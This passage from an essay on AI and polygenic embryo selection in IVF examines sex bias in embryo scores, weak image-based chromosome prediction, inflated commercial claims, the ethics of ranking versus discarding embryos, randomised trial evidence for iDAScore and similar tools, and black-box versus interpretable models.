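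A clinic could avoid much of the confusion by calling an embryo "more likely to implant" instead of "better". This would be easy to do, though it wouldn't satisfy anyone who objects to choosing between embryos at all.

### Whether scores favour male embryos

People who defend the score as simply a forecast assume that it depends only on the chance of pregnancy. Researchers have tested that assumption most directly for the embryo's sex, which genetic testing reveals.

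*Assessing Sex-Based Disparities in Embryo Selection Algorithms* (Popa, He and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of assessing 1,411 embryos. Embryologists graded them on the Gardner scale, and an older machine-learning tool, KIDScore D3, and a deep-learning model, CHLOE EQ, each scored them. Male embryos were more likely to get high Gardner grades (p < 0.00001) and high KIDScores (p = 0.018). The researchers called the gap marginal, and the scores of male and female embryos overlapped too much for anyone to use them to choose a child's sex. They found no significant difference for CHLOE EQ (p = 0.208).

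The later preprint *Embryo selection tools in IVF can favour XY embryos* reports the same pattern in 1,334 embryos. In the researchers' simulations, the bias could modestly shift the proportion of boys in countries where IVF is common. The shift would be hard to see in national figures. If IVF accounted for 8.5% of births and grading raised the share of boys among IVF babies by two percentage points, the share of boys among all babies would rise by 0.17 points.

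Records of births point mostly the same way for grading by eye:

| Study | Sample | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| *Sex ratio shift after frozen single blastocyst transfer* | 6,361 single births in Shanghai and Wuhan | Better grades went with more boys, especially grades for expansion and the outer layer |
| *Sex ratio imbalance following blastocyst transfer* | Births after single blastocyst transfer | Odds of a boy 1.76 times as high for the top outer-layer grade as for the lowest |
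| *Embryo quality, ploidy, and transfer outcomes in male versus female* | 3,708 embryos from 578 women at a private centre | No difference in grades between the sexes |

An odds ratio of 1.76 means that if half the babies from the lowest grade were boys, about 64% of those from the top grade would be. In another group of 1,210 babies, 60% of those from high-quality blastocysts were boys, compared with 49.7% of those from poor-quality ones. The private centre's result suggests that the effect may depend on the laboratory.

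Helen O'Neill, one of the researchers behind the preprint, offers an explanation in The Persistent's *IVF might be making more boys*. Female cells carry two X chromosomes and have to switch one off, which may temporarily slow a female embryo's development. Embryos that develop quickly get higher grades, which gives male embryos an advantage.

A higher score for male embryos would be accurate if they were more likely to become babies, but the evidence is mixed. Frisch, Zhang and colleagues found that sex made no difference to the outcome once doctors transferred a chromosomally normal embryo, so a male advantage in the score looks like an error among tested embryos. Some of the advantage may be real among untested embryos, because several studies, including the one of 3,708 embryos, found more chromosome errors in females. *Inner Cell Mass Grade and Earlier Blastulation Are Associated with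 Pregnancy Outcomes* found that the only visible feature associated with live birth was the day of freezing among male embryos and the grade of the inner cell mass among females. One grading rule may therefore predict less well for one sex than for the other.

Embryo images carry some information about sex. *Can AI predict an embryo's sex before we can?* (2026), a Royal Society news release on Scimex, describes a model trained on more than 500 videos that identified sex with 61% accuracy after the eight-cell stage, around day three. In a conference talk, VerMilyea (2023) presented a model that was wrong 25 to 30% of the time even when it was most confident, and raised the possibility of using such models where the law forbids genetic testing for sex selection. The CHLOE EQ result suggests that developers can avoid favouring male embryos, but they have to check each model.

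### How well images predict chromosomes

Chromosomes are a harder case than sex, because favouring embryos with normal chromosomes is partly what a score is meant to do. For image models, ASRM gives accuracies of 60 to 75% and an area under the curve of 0.76. These measure different things, though the numbers look fairly similar. An area under the curve of 0.76 means the model scores a normal embryo above an abnormal one about 76 times in 100.

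Accuracy is the share of embryos that a model labels correctly, and it can be very misleading when one label is much more common than the other. Chang puts the accuracy of models that use still images at about 70%, and the expected rate of chromosome errors among a 41-year-old's blastocysts at nearly 70%. A program that labelled all her embryos abnormal without examining them would be right almost as often as these models are on average.

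The tests by Maekawa and colleagues had a similar result. On one test set, their model was right 67.6% of the time, while calling every embryo abnormal would have been right about 70% of the time, since their published results imply that about 30% were normal. The model still had some skill, with an area under the curve of 0.738. On a second set of 157 embryos from a clinic that had not supplied training data, the area was 0.759, and the model kept 81.3% of the normal embryos but also about half of the abnormal ones.

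Even these figures probably overstate how well a model can rank one patient's embryos. Older women have more abnormal embryos, so a model that knows the mother's age can do fairly well across many patients. But every embryo in a cohort has the same mother, so her age doesn't help in choosing between them. Maekawa and colleagues checked their model within age groups and found that the videos still helped, but the groups were too small for a precise estimate.

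*Enhancing clinical utility* confirms the weak result for iDAScore, with an area under the curve of 0.612 for identifying normal chromosomes, or 0.688 with clinical information added. Palmer and colleagues had 19 embryologists and a program called ERICA each try to pick out chromosomally normal embryos from pictures. Both beat random choice, and ERICA beat the embryologists on the first attempt. Six of the study's authors had stakes in companies in the field.

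*Towards Automation in IVF* argues that developers should stop trying to predict an embryo's chromosomal status from images and should help embryologists find the embryo most likely to lead to a live birth. This would keep the purpose of the score clear, though the score would still tend slightly to rank aneuploid embryos lower.

### What polygenic companies sell

A polygenic score predicts something about the person who may be born, so it can't be defended as only a forecast of pregnancy. Raz and colleagues date the commercial interest in AI-assisted versions to 2023, when the American company Orchid announced its service. Orchid concentrates on disease and, in marketing copy quoted by Fechtel, invites customers to "take the first step towards having healthy kids". Nucleus, which promised smarter and taller babies in its subway slogans, began selling embryo reports in 2025 for about $6,000.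 Herasight, which emerged the same year, charged as much as $50,000. A Herasight scientist claimed that customers could raise their children's IQ by up to nine points, and the company called its predictor of cognitive ability the most powerful in the world.

Gènéthique's *PMA : une entreprise propose un nouvel outil de tri des embryons* (2026) reported in November that Herasight had added a predictor of major depression to what it offers IVF patients. Gènéthique is a French bioethics news service that the Fondation Jérôme Lejeune set up, so it is unsympathetic to embryo selection, but it quotes the company's own description of the product.

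Geneticists outside these companies expect much smaller effects. In 2019 Shai Carmi of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and his colleagues estimated that, with the scores then available, choosing a couple's top-scoring embryo over an average one of their own would add about 2.5 centimetres of height or 2.5 IQ points. They also looked at large families whose children had grown up, and in most of them the child with the highest genetic score for height was not the tallest.

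Scores have improved since then, but the number of embryos limits what any score can do. The expected gain is roughly

*gain = k × 15 × √(R² ÷ 2)*

where 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, the usual measure of how widely people's scores spread around the average, and R² is the share of the variation between people that the score explains. Dividing by two allows for the fact that siblings differ less genetically than strangers do. The factor k is how far the best of the couple's embryos stands above their average, in standard deviations: about 0.56 for two embryos, 1.03 for four and 1.87 for twenty. If a score explains 10% of the variation, choosing from four embryos gains about 3.5 IQ points. If it explains 20%, the gain from four is about 5, and reaching nine takes around twenty embryos, far more than the two to four blastocysts in a typical cohort.

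The formula also assumes that the score predicts differences between siblings as well as it does between strangers. In 2019 Saskia Selzam and colleagues found that scores for intelligence and school achievement predict less well between siblings. Such scores partly reflect the better-off homes that parents with certain genes tend to give their children, and all the embryos in a cohort would share the same home.

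ASRM's ethics committee reports that polygenic scores for diseases account for only 5 to 10% of clinical variation. Most of the underlying data come from adults of western European descent, so the scores may work less well for other families. Nobody can yet know how well a score predicts a disease that an embryo might develop in 2080, in an environment the adults in the databases never lived in.

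### The type 1 diabetes example

The committee's example shows how a real but tiny benefit can look large. For parents of European ancestry, choosing embryos by polygenic score could cut a child's risk of type 1 diabetes by 35%. About 0.34% of Americans have the condition, so the risk would fall by 0.12 percentage points, to 0.22%.

Selection would reduce the number of children with type 1 diabetes from about 34 in 10,000 to about 22, a drop of about 35%. Roughly 830 couples would have to choose by score for one fewer child to have the disease. The 35% is correct, but a company that advertises only that figure leaves out the absolute reduction, which a couple most needs to know.

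The benefit would be larger for a family already affected. If a couple's children had a 5% risk, and choosing an embryo by its score still lowered it by 35%, the risk would fall by 1.75 percentage points, which would avoid one case for every 57 such couples. These couples might reasonably care about that. For most others, a difference of 0.12 percentage points shouldn't outweigh even a slightly better chance of implantation.

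Todd Lencz, Carmi and others found in 2021 that parents gain almost nothing if they only rule out embryos with very high risk scores, but can lower the relative risk of disease substantially by choosing the embryo with the lowest score, provided they have enough embryos. So any benefit from polygenic scoring comes mostly from ranking embryos with ordinary risks rather than avoiding the few with very high risk. That makes it harder to present the practice as simply an extension of testing for Tay-Sachs disease.

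### Where a judgment about a life begins

A risk score for diabetes is a forecast, which can be accurate or inaccurate. Using it to call one embryo's prospects better adds a judgment about the quality of a life. With diabetes almost everyone makes the same judgment, so it is easy to overlook. It is easier to see when a company weighs one condition against another, as in the Embryo Health Score. ASRM's committee points out that a panel covering only some diseases creates a hierarchy among diseases, which may make the omitted ones seem less important.

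Using an implantation score requires no such judgment. It assumes only that the patient wants a baby, which she has usually made clear by starting treatment. The most defensible distinction seems to be that a score becomes part of a judgment about a life when people use it to prefer one future person's characteristics to another's. By that test, choosing an embryo by predicted height, intelligence or risk of depression involves such a judgment, while choosing by predicted heartbeat does not. Models that predict chromosomal abnormalities from images fall between the two, since they forecast both miscarriage and Down syndrome without distinguishing them.

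Many people draw the line elsewhere. Catholic critics and groups such as Rehumanize International object to any selection that leaves embryos behind, so they object even to implantation scores. ASRM separates disease from traits such as height, and much of the American public seems to agree. Raz and colleagues cite a survey in which about 72% of respondents supported polygenic screening in principle but only 30% supported it for non-medical traits. The disability objection casts doubt on that division, because listing diseases to avoid also implies a judgment about the lives of people who have them. Calling a condition a disease does little to settle whether it makes a life worse. Depression, for example, can be disabling or fatal, but many people with a history of it would not say they had been given a worse life.

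Others think this distinction matters less than critics suppose. Tellier and colleagues describe an "embryo choice problem" in which parents with several viable embryos must choose one anyway, and DNA gives them more information to choose with. According to Pelliccioni, an article in The Economist endorsed screening for illness, height and IQ mainly because parents want to give their children the best chance in life. By contrast, *There is a word for this, and that word is ‘eugenics’* (Ball, 2026) calls a company's service for choosing the most genetically acceptable embryo sinister.

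Tellier and colleagues are right that patients who have to choose one embryo aren't thereby condemning the others. Savulescu, too, can say that a life with asthma would go somewhat less well without thinking that the person living it would matter less. But information about embryos isn't neutral just because patients have to choose. A couple who receive an IQ estimate for each embryo have to decide whether to use it. Ilic (2026), in *Embryo testing*, asks where to draw the line between information and selection, now that technology reveals more about embryos than is clinically useful. In practice, a clinic crosses that line when it uses the information to rank the embryos for the patient.

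Raz and colleagues expect clinics to offer implantation scores and polygenic scores together soon. If a clinic merged them into one ranking, a patient could choose the top embryo believing it was the most likely to implant, when it ranked first because of a slightly lower predicted risk of depression. Showing her the two scores separately would at least let her see that she was making two decisions.

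## What ranking changes: the order of transfer, discarded embryos and births

A clinic can use embryo scores to decide the order of transfer, which embryos to discard, or both. The two decisions affect the patient and the embryos differently, as an example with four embryos shows.

### Four embryos

Suppose a patient has four frozen embryos whose chances of becoming a baby after transfer are 50%, 40%, 30% and 20%. Her doctor transfers them one at a time until she has a baby, and a failed transfer does not change the chances of the remaining embryos.

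She ends up without a baby only if all four transfers fail. The chance of that is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8, or 16.8%. The product is the same in any order, so she has an 83.2% chance of a baby whichever embryo is transferred first.

The order does change how many transfers she is likely to need. If the doctor starts with the strongest embryo, she has a 50% chance of needing a second transfer, a 30% chance of needing a third and a 21% chance of needing a fourth. Including the first, that is an average of 2.01 transfers. Starting with the weakest embryo gives an average of 2.70. The table also shows what happens if the clinic draws lots or throws the weakest embryo away.

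| | Strongest first | Drawn by lot | Weakest first | Strongest first, weakest discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth from the 50% embryo | 50.0% | 31.5% | 16.8% | 50.0% |
| Birth from the 40% embryo | 20.0% | 23.8% | 22.4% | 20.0% |
| Birth from the 30% embryo | 9.0% | 17.0% | 24.0% | 9.0% |
| Birth from the 20% embryo | 4.2% | 10.8% | 20.0% | 0% |
| Any birth | 83.2% | 83.2% | 83.2% | 79.0% |
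| Average transfers | 2.01 | 2.33 | 2.70 | 1.80 |

Dirican (2026), in *Automation in the IVF laboratory in 2026*, argues that reordering a frozen cohort cannot change a patient's overall chance of a live birth, because she eventually receives every viable embryo. Better ranking can only bring the pregnancy sooner, with fewer transfers and perhaps fewer miscarriages. The review *Artificial intelligence in human-assisted reproduction* (2026) also concludes that embryo selection has little room to improve treatment, and that researchers have focused on it too much.

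Dirican's point holds even if the embryos' chances are linked, for example by a problem with the uterus that affects all of them, but not for patients who stop early, because they run out of money or can't face another failure. For them, a good ranking leads to more babies. A patient who would stop after two failed transfers has a 70% chance of a baby if her doctor starts with the strongest embryos and 44% if the doctor starts with the weakest.

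### Ordering and discarding

Putting the weakest embryo last doesn't lower the patient's chance of a baby as long as she is willing to keep having transfers until one succeeds or no embryos remain. Discarding it lowers her chance from 83.2% to 79%, which is about one fewer baby for every 24 patients in her position. Those 24 patients would also have about five fewer transfers in total.

If she wants two children, the chance that she will need the fourth embryo rises from 21% to 65%, and discarding it means about 13 fewer babies per hundred patients instead of four.

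Ordering affects the weakest embryo more than discarding does. Its chance of birth is 20% if it is transferred first and 4.2% if it is transferred last, so going last removes most of its chance and discarding it removes only the small remainder. The stronger embryos gain what it loses by going last, because the patient's total chance of a birth stays at 83.2%. Ordering therefore has a large influence on who is born, even when it doesn't affect whether the patient has a baby.

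People can reasonably disagree about whether ranking embryos or discarding them is worse. Someone concerned only with the patient can accept ranking and object to discarding. Someone who thinks every embryo has an equal claim to a chance of life has reason to object to ranking too, and might prefer a lottery, although in this example even a lottery leaves the weakest embryo with about a third of the strongest one's chance of birth. Someone who wants as many embryos as possible to survive, and doesn't mind which, has no reason to object to the order of transfer.

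Clinics that advertise their success rate per transfer also have an incentive to discard embryos. If the clinic in the example keeps all four embryos, 41% of its transfers lead to a birth. If it discards the weakest, 44% do, but fewer of its patients have a baby.

A test can raise the birth rate per transfer and lower it per patient if it leads clinics to discard embryos that would have become babies. This may explain part of a long argument about chromosome testing. The fertility doctor David Sable told Scientific American that biopsy testing has been associated with more live births. But in American records from 2014 to 2018, which *Novel embryo selection strategies* cites, women under 35 who used genetic testing had fewer births per course of treatment than those who didn't, while older women had about the same number with or without it. The women who chose testing may have differed from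 the others in ways that the records don't show.

### Embryos lost to unproven tests

In *Novel embryo selection strategies*, Alex Polyakov, a fertility specialist in Melbourne, and three colleagues, including Savulescu, argue that clinics may use unproven tests to rank embryos but not to discard them. They assume that an embryo is not harmed by being transferred late or never, so they object on the patient's behalf. Discarding an embryo that a test wrongly labels abnormal could deprive her of a healthy child. They would keep low-ranked embryos frozen until the patient has no better ones left or no longer wants treatment, then let her decide, after counselling, what to do with them.

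Clinics have adopted an embryo test too early before. From the 1990s, many embryologists removed a cell from embryos two or three days old, checked a few of its chromosomes and discarded the embryos that looked abnormal. A randomised trial in 2007 found that 35% of women who had ordinary IVF had a live birth, compared with 24% of women whose embryos were screened this way. The biopsy probably damaged some embryos, and the test probably mislabelled others. Image scoring can't cause biopsy damage because it doesn't remove any cells.

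The other case is closer to image scoring. In May 2019 Monash IVF, a large Australian company, began selling a test of the fluid in which an embryo grows, which contains traces of the embryo's DNA. It cost A$495 and required no biopsy. In the year to June 2020 the test classed 71% of 977 embryos as abnormal, while the established biopsy test in the same laboratory classed 45% of 568 as abnormal. If the two groups of embryos were alike, the new test labelled about 250 more embryos abnormal than a biopsy would have. The clinic reportedly discarded embryos because of the result. In the previous year, women who used the fluid test had 36 babies per hundred patients, and women who used the biopsy had 48. Patients sued, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay A$56 million without admitting liability.

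Polyakov and colleagues calculate that testing 55 embryos with each method would have been enough to reveal the discrepancy. If the clinic had also kept the "abnormal" embryos frozen, it could have retested them when the error was discovered.

Image scores make similar mistakes. Kishida and Nishizawa (2025), in *Usefulness of embryo evaluation via artificial intelligence–based image analysis*, looked back at 198 transfers of frozen embryos in Japan and scored each embryo with the Life Whisperer software. Of the 56 embryos rated "excellent", 64% led to a fetal heartbeat, compared with 28% (8 of 29) of those rated "poor". The software had some skill, but a clinic that discarded every "poor" embryo would have thrown away the eight that led to a heartbeat. With only 29 embryos in the "poor" group, its true rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 46%. Staff had already judged all of these embryos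 good enough to transfer, so other embryos with low scores would probably do worse.

That last problem affects every attempt to set a cut-off. Clinics rarely transfer the embryos that look worst, so hardly anyone knows how many would have become babies. iDAScore was trained to count discarded embryos as failures, so its scores can identify embryos that resemble those embryologists discard, but they provide very little evidence about whether embryologists were right to discard them.

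Discarding an embryo is still sometimes reasonable. If an embryo has a 1% chance of leading to a birth, a hundred women would have to go through a transfer for one to have a baby, and most patients would rather spend the time and money on another egg collection. But no image score has been shown to identify embryos with so little chance. Until one has, a patient who discards a low-scored embryo saves some storage fees but may lose her only chance of a second child.

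### The first trial of deep learning

The case for using software instead of embryologists to rank embryos depends on whether the software ranks them better. When Afnan and colleagues called for randomised trials in 2021, nobody had published one of AI embryo selection. The first trial of a deep-learning model came in 2024.

*Deep learning versus manual morphology-based embryo selection in IVF* (Illingworth, Venetis and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of 1,066 women at 14 clinics in Australia and Europe. The trial was open to women under 42 who had at least two early blastocysts on day five. An embryologist first chose each woman's best embryo by its Gardner grade, following a fixed order of preference. A computer then randomly assigned each woman to one of two groups of 533. Doctors transferred the embryologist's choice in the control group and the embryo with the highest iDAScore in the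 other. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew how the embryo had been chosen until after the first transfer.

In the iDAScore group 46.5% of women became pregnant, compared with 48.2% in the control group, counting only pregnancies in which a scan showed a heartbeat after seven to nine weeks. There were 212 live births in the iDAScore group and 232 in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

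This was a noninferiority trial, designed to test whether the software was no more than five percentage points worse than the embryologists, a margin Illingworth and colleagues had set beforehand. The observed gap was 1.7 points in the embryologists' favour, but given the size of the trial, the true difference could plausibly lie anywhere from 7.7 points in their favour to 4.3 points in the software's. Because the software could have been more than five points worse, the researchers could not conclude that it was noninferior, but they did not show that it was worse either.

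Illingworth and colleagues had assumed that about 35% of women would become pregnant and that the software would do at least five percentage points better than the embryologists. The embryologists did much better than expected, possibly because all 14 clinics had to grade embryos by the same rules. The researchers estimate that a trial able to settle the question at these pregnancy rates would need about 7,800 patients.

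The trial provides even less evidence about the cases where the software changes which embryo is chosen. In the iDAScore group, the software and the embryologist chose the same embryo for 344 of 523 patients, or 65.8%, so any effect has to come from the other third. A gap of 1.7 percentage points overall therefore corresponds to a gap of about five points among women for whom the two choices differed. Likewise, a margin of five points overall would allow the software to be nearly 15 points worse when it overruled the embryologist.

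In that third of patients, the software changed which embryo had the first chance of becoming a child, and the trial did not show that this benefited the patients. If embryos have no moral claims of their own, the change wronged nobody. But a clinic can't defend it by saying that it helps patients have a baby sooner, because the evidence so far doesn't show that.

In a comparison of 38 patients, staff took an average of 21 seconds to choose an embryo with iDAScore and 208 seconds by eye. These times cover a patient's whole cohort of embryos, so the software saves about three minutes per patient. That matters to a busy laboratory, but a patient would hardly notice it, and it would be hard to justify charging her for it.

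Results for frozen embryos were less encouraging. When clinics froze all of a woman's embryos before the first transfer, 49.5% of women became pregnant with the software's choice and 61.3% with the embryologist's. With fresh transfers, the rates were 48.1% for the software and 44.5% for the embryologist. Illingworth and colleagues suggest that the software may favour embryos that survive freezing less well, or that the difference may be chance. The 61.3% does look unusually high, but ranking matters most for frozen cohorts because they tend to have more embryos.

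Vitrolife, which makes iDAScore, paid for the trial, and its employees helped design it and write the report, but independent organisations collected and analysed the data. Because the trial's result was unfavourable to Vitrolife, the company's involvement is little reason to doubt the result.

In the trial, the clinics froze every remaining embryo that met their normal standards. In the iDAScore group, they also froze embryos that fell short of those standards if the cavity had expanded far enough and the score was 5 or higher. The score could therefore lead clinics to keep an embryo but not to discard one, as Polyakov and colleagues recommend, so the trial did not test discarding embryos by score.

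### Trials of time-lapse selection

Before deep learning, developers wrote software that scored embryos by the timing of events such as cell divisions, which cameras in incubators recorded. These programs have also not led to more pregnancies in trials.

SelecTIMO, a Dutch trial at 15 fertility clinics, compared three groups to separate the effect of embryo-selection software from that of the camera incubator, according to *Cost-effectiveness of time-lapse monitoring with or without the use of embryo selection*. In one group, embryos stayed in the camera incubator throughout, and embryologists chose among them on day three with the help of a program called Eeva. In another, embryos stayed in the same type of incubator but embryologists chose by eye. In the control group, staff took the embryos out to examine them in the usual way. Kieslinger and colleagues, who ran the trial, found no difference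 in pregnancies between the groups. About half of the couples in each had an ongoing pregnancy within a year. Illingworth and colleagues cite another trial, of Vitrolife's older KIDScore tool, which also found no difference.

Bhide, Srikantharajah and colleagues (2020), in *TILT*, describe a similar three-way design, which researchers used with nearly 1,600 people in the United Kingdom and Hong Kong. The Chinese University of Hong Kong's *Clinical outcomes among three embryo incubation and selection methods in the study* (2024) reports live birth rates of 33.7% with selection by the time-lapse system, 33.0% with ordinary incubators and grading under a microscope, and 36.6% when embryos stayed in the camera incubator and embryologists chose by eye. None of these differences was statistically significant, and they give no hint that the scoring improved on the camera incubator alone.

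According to Dirican, the most recent review by Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical trials, also found no evidence of a difference in live births or pregnancies with time-lapse incubators. The review pooled nine trials with 2,955 participants and rated the quality of the evidence as low or very low.

### The LOTUS trial

The most favourable randomised evidence comes from LOTUS, an American trial of Embryo Predict, Alife Health's program for scoring an embryo from a single still image. The FDA (2026) describes the trial in the summary it published when it cleared the program in May. Seven clinics enrolled 444 patients. In one group, embryologists chose embryos by their usual grading. In the other, they graded the embryos the same way, then used the software's score to choose among those suitable for transfer, though they could overrule it.

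Innolitics's digest of the FDA summary gives a pregnancy rate of 72.9% in the software group and 68.0% in the control group. Chang reports that the software met the trial's test of noninferiority. Scientific American mentions a small 2025 trial, probably LOTUS, in which AI did at least as well as traditional methods.

LOTUS was too small to show that the software is better. Innolitics lists only 283 of the 444 patients in the main analysis. If they were split evenly between the two groups, a rough calculation puts the true difference anywhere from about six points worse to fifteen points better with the software. In LOTUS the software advised an embryologist, whereas in Illingworth's trial it chose alone. Software may well do no harm as an adviser and do slightly worse than an embryologist on its own, but comparing the two trials can't show this because they used different products and different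 patients.

The King's Global Affairs headline that AI embryo selection "keeps failing its trials" is somewhat too strong, given the LOTUS results. The article's more careful statement, that the tools have done no better than embryologists, is fair. In 2026 the clinical embryologist Mina Alikani likewise told Scientific American that the evidence does not yet show superior results.

### Why accuracy on past cases misleads

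AI looks much better in studies of past cases than in the trials. In *Evaluation of the Clinical Efficacy and Trust in AI-Assisted Embryo Ranking*, a model answered 59 of 90 test questions correctly, compared with 34 for embryologists. Scientific American cites a 2023 review in which AI models predicted pregnancy with 81.5% accuracy and embryologists with 51%.

One reason for the difference is the mother's age, which inflates a model's accuracy when it is measured across patients, as it does with chromosome predictions. In British statistics for 2024, 38% of embryos transferred to patients aged 18 to 34 led to a birth, compared with 8% of those transferred to patients aged 43 and 44. In a test on 100 embryos from each group, a program with no information about the embryos themselves could predict births better than chance by giving every embryo from the younger group a high score and every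 embryo from the older group a low one.

For a program that ranks embryos only by the patient's age group, the AUC can be found by pairing every embryo that led to a birth with every one that didn't. In about 49% of these pairs, the successful embryo comes from a younger age group, so the program ranks it higher, which is correct. In about 44%, both embryos come from the same age group, and these ties count as half. The program is wrong in the remaining 7%. Its AUC is therefore 0.49 plus 0.22, or 0.71.

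The program's overall AUC equals the best published figure for the later version of iDAScore, but the program gives every embryo in a cohort the same score. Its AUC within any one cohort is therefore 0.5, and it cannot rank the embryos.

Many real models include the mother's age among their predictors. *Clinical evaluation and predictive model development of AI-based non-invasive embryo selection* reports an AUC of 0.89 over 300 treatment cycles for a model whose predictors included the mother's age and a hormone that indicates how many eggs she has left. The 81.5% in the 2023 review was also for models that used clinical information about the patient as well as pictures. Such models may be more useful for telling a patient her chances than for choosing between her embryos.

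According to the FDA, Embryo Predict's final formula combines the image score with the patient's age, the day of culture and whether the eggs came from a donor. In a formula of that type, her age normally raises or lowers all her embryos' scores together, so their order doesn't change. The scores of a model that uses only video could still depend indirectly on age, since older women's embryos more often have chromosome errors that affect how they develop.

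Testing a model on patients of similar age removes most of this advantage. Chang cites a study in which the AUC rose with age, from 0.596 among women under 35 to 0.768 among those aged 43 and over, and concludes that older patients may benefit most from AI. Illingworth and colleagues found no sign of this among the women over 35 in their trial. In that group, 37.3% became pregnant with the software's choice and 39.0% with the embryologist's. However, the trial was meant for women under 42, so it provides little evidence about those aged 43 and over. Older patients also tend to have fewer blastocysts, and ranking requires at least two.

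Another problem with past cases is that researchers know the outcome only for embryos that doctors transferred, which are nearly always the ones an embryologist preferred. When the software would have chosen a different embryo, that embryo is often still frozen, so nobody knows whether it would have done better. Researchers can find out in a trial, because doctors transfer the software's choice. This supports ASRM's view that developers should test their models in real use, preferably in a randomised trial.

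### Trials under way

Two trials, under way or planned, come closer to testing what ranking can do. One will use DNA from the fluid around the embryo, as Monash IVF did, but to rank embryos. *Noninvasive Implantation Potential vs Morphology-Based Selection in IVF Single Blastocyst Transfer* (2026) describes a plan to recruit 520 women, most likely to be over 35 or to have had repeated miscarriages. In one group, software will rank embryos by combining the DNA result with their appearance and speed of development. The main outcome is a live birth after the first transfer. The researchers will also count births over the following year, which should show whether any gain at the first transfer lasts.

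The other trial, in Brussels, is the only one so far that measures how many transfers a patient needs. Earlier trials looked mainly at the first transfer, although a ranking covers all of a patient's embryos. Syfrah (2025), a website that tracks clinical trials, lists a target of 1,325 patients, all of whom will have their embryos frozen. Either iDAScore or an embryologist will rank each patient's embryos, and doctors will transfer them one by one in that order until the patient is pregnant or has none left. Recruitment began in December 2025, and the researchers expect to finish collecting the main results in December 2028.

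## Whether it matters that a machine does the ranking

If the Brussels trial shows that iDAScore and embryologists rank embryos equally well, patients would have no medical reason to prefer either, but some would still object to the software. The complaint that AI dehumanises embryos is weak, because embryologists also judge embryos by their appearance. It is harder to dismiss the complaints that nobody can see why the software ranks embryos as it does, that nobody may be answerable for its mistakes, that a machine should not decide who gets a chance to live, and that clinics may not tell patients they use the software.

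### Scores without reasons

iDAScore turns a video into a number through a very long chain of calculations. Its developers can inspect every step, but nobody can tell from the steps why one embryo scored 7.9 and another 5.2. Computer scientists call this a black-box model. An interpretable model has few enough inputs, and simple enough rules, for a person to follow. It might be a formula that adds points for cells of even size and subtracts them for stray fragments.

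Afnan and colleagues, including the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin and Savulescu, argued that clinics should choose embryos with interpretable models. They worried about hidden bias, since an embryologist can't tell from a score alone whether the model favours, say, male embryos. They also worried about "machine paternalism". A doctor acts paternalistically when she decides what is good for a patient without asking. A clinic that follows a black-box score may do the same unknowingly, because following the score may mean giving up something the parents care about more than a quick pregnancy, and the embryologist can't discuss a trade-off she doesn't know about.

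Many patients are happy to leave the choice to the clinic, and accepting a decision that a patient has knowingly handed over isn't paternalistic as long as the clinic pursues what the patient wants. With an implantation score, it mostly does. The charge of paternalism has more force against a score that combines several aims, such as pregnancy and later health. Even an interpretable formula wouldn't remove the problem if the clinic never showed the patient how much weight each aim had.

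In a 2019 essay that Koplin and colleagues discuss, Alex London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, made the best-known case against insisting on explanations. Doctors prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder because it works, although nobody fully understands how. London argues that much medical knowledge is like this, and that doctors should therefore consider whether a tool is accurate before whether they can explain it. He calls a blanket preference for explainable models, even when they are less accurate, a "lethal prejudice".

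Good explanations can also mislead. In the 1980s cardiologists gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, on the sensible theory that these beats led to sudden death. When researchers tested two of the drugs in a randomised trial, 63 of 755 patients taking them died, compared with 26 of 743 taking a placebo.

London's argument does little so far to justify opaque embryo scores, because he accepts opacity for the sake of accuracy, and no trial has shown that software ranks embryos better than embryologists do. A less accurate cancer test can lead to deaths, whereas a slightly less accurate ranking leads to an extra failed transfer for some patients. A patient might accept that risk in order to know the reasons for a ranking. Koplin and colleagues add that staff may ignore a model they don't trust, so a less accurate model that they do trust could help more patients.

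Other philosophers ask why anyone should expect more openness from software than from people. Embryologists often can't fully explain their choices, and may come up with their reasons afterwards. This is a fair point about any single choice, but a patient can ask an embryologist a follow-up question. An embryologist's quirks also affect only her own patients, while a quirk in a popular product affects every clinic that buys it. This difference in reach is one of degree, since embryologists everywhere learn the same Gardner scale, and grading by eye seems to favour male embryos in several laboratories.

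### Interpretable embryo models

When choosing among embryos, an embryologist records features, such as the timing of the first divisions, and then weighs them to produce a ranking. In *A brief history of artificial intelligence embryo selection*, Lee, Natalwala and colleagues (2023) classify software by how it handles these two steps. A "black-box" system goes straight from the video to the ranking. A "matte-box" system records recognisable features first but ranks the embryos by a method nobody can follow. A "glass-box" system ranks them by a method people can follow, although a neural network may still have recorded the features.

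Few developers had built glass-box systems by 2023. Lee and colleagues describe one that sorts three-day-old embryos into five groups using only two measurements, how long the embryo spends with two cells and how long with three. They also cite a comparison, based on 8,147 embryos, of twelve methods for predicting whether an embryo has normal chromosomes, in which logistic regression performed best. Logistic regression multiplies each measurement by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so anyone can read the weights.

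Several groups have published interpretable models since then. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Assisted Reproductive Technology* (Kritsotaki, Diamantidis and colleagues, 2026) reviews a model that gives separate scores to the inner cell mass and the outer layer, the two parts that embryologists already grade by letter. Its developers trained it on 2,760 blastocysts and applied it to 15,228 whose outcomes they knew. Live birth rates rose steadily with both scores.

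The review also covers a single-centre test of an interpretable tool, in which 250 patients chose between a software ranking and ordinary grading. The implantation rate was 80.87% with the software and 68.15% without it, but the researchers saw no difference in live births. Because the patients chose their own group, those who picked the software may have differed from the others in ways that affected the result.

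The most fully described recent system is *EmbryoProfiler*, which a team from Harvard and a Tel Aviv hospital built from records of 47,336 embryos. Neural networks measure each embryo's timing, cell shapes, fragments and growth. A second program combines these measurements, and the mother's age if the clinic chooses to include it, into a score from 0 to 100 for the chance of a live birth. Coloured bars beside the score show how much each group of features raised or lowered it.

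Its AUC was 0.83 over all the test embryos and 0.70 among those that doctors had transferred. The second figure is close to iDAScore's 0.71 on day-five transfers, but the comparison is loose. Many of the Tel Aviv transfers took place on day two or three, when prediction is harder, and the model uses the mother's age, which makes its AUC higher than it would be within one cohort.

The team's trial run gives an example of how seeing the measurements helps embryologists. Clinics don't transfer an embryo that starts out with three of the small bodies that hold the parents' DNA instead of two. The software flagged one embryo as uncertain because some frames seemed to show a third. The reviewer looked at those frames, saw that the third body was a fluid-filled bubble, and corrected the count. If the software had given only a black-box score, the error might have lowered the score without anyone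 noticing.

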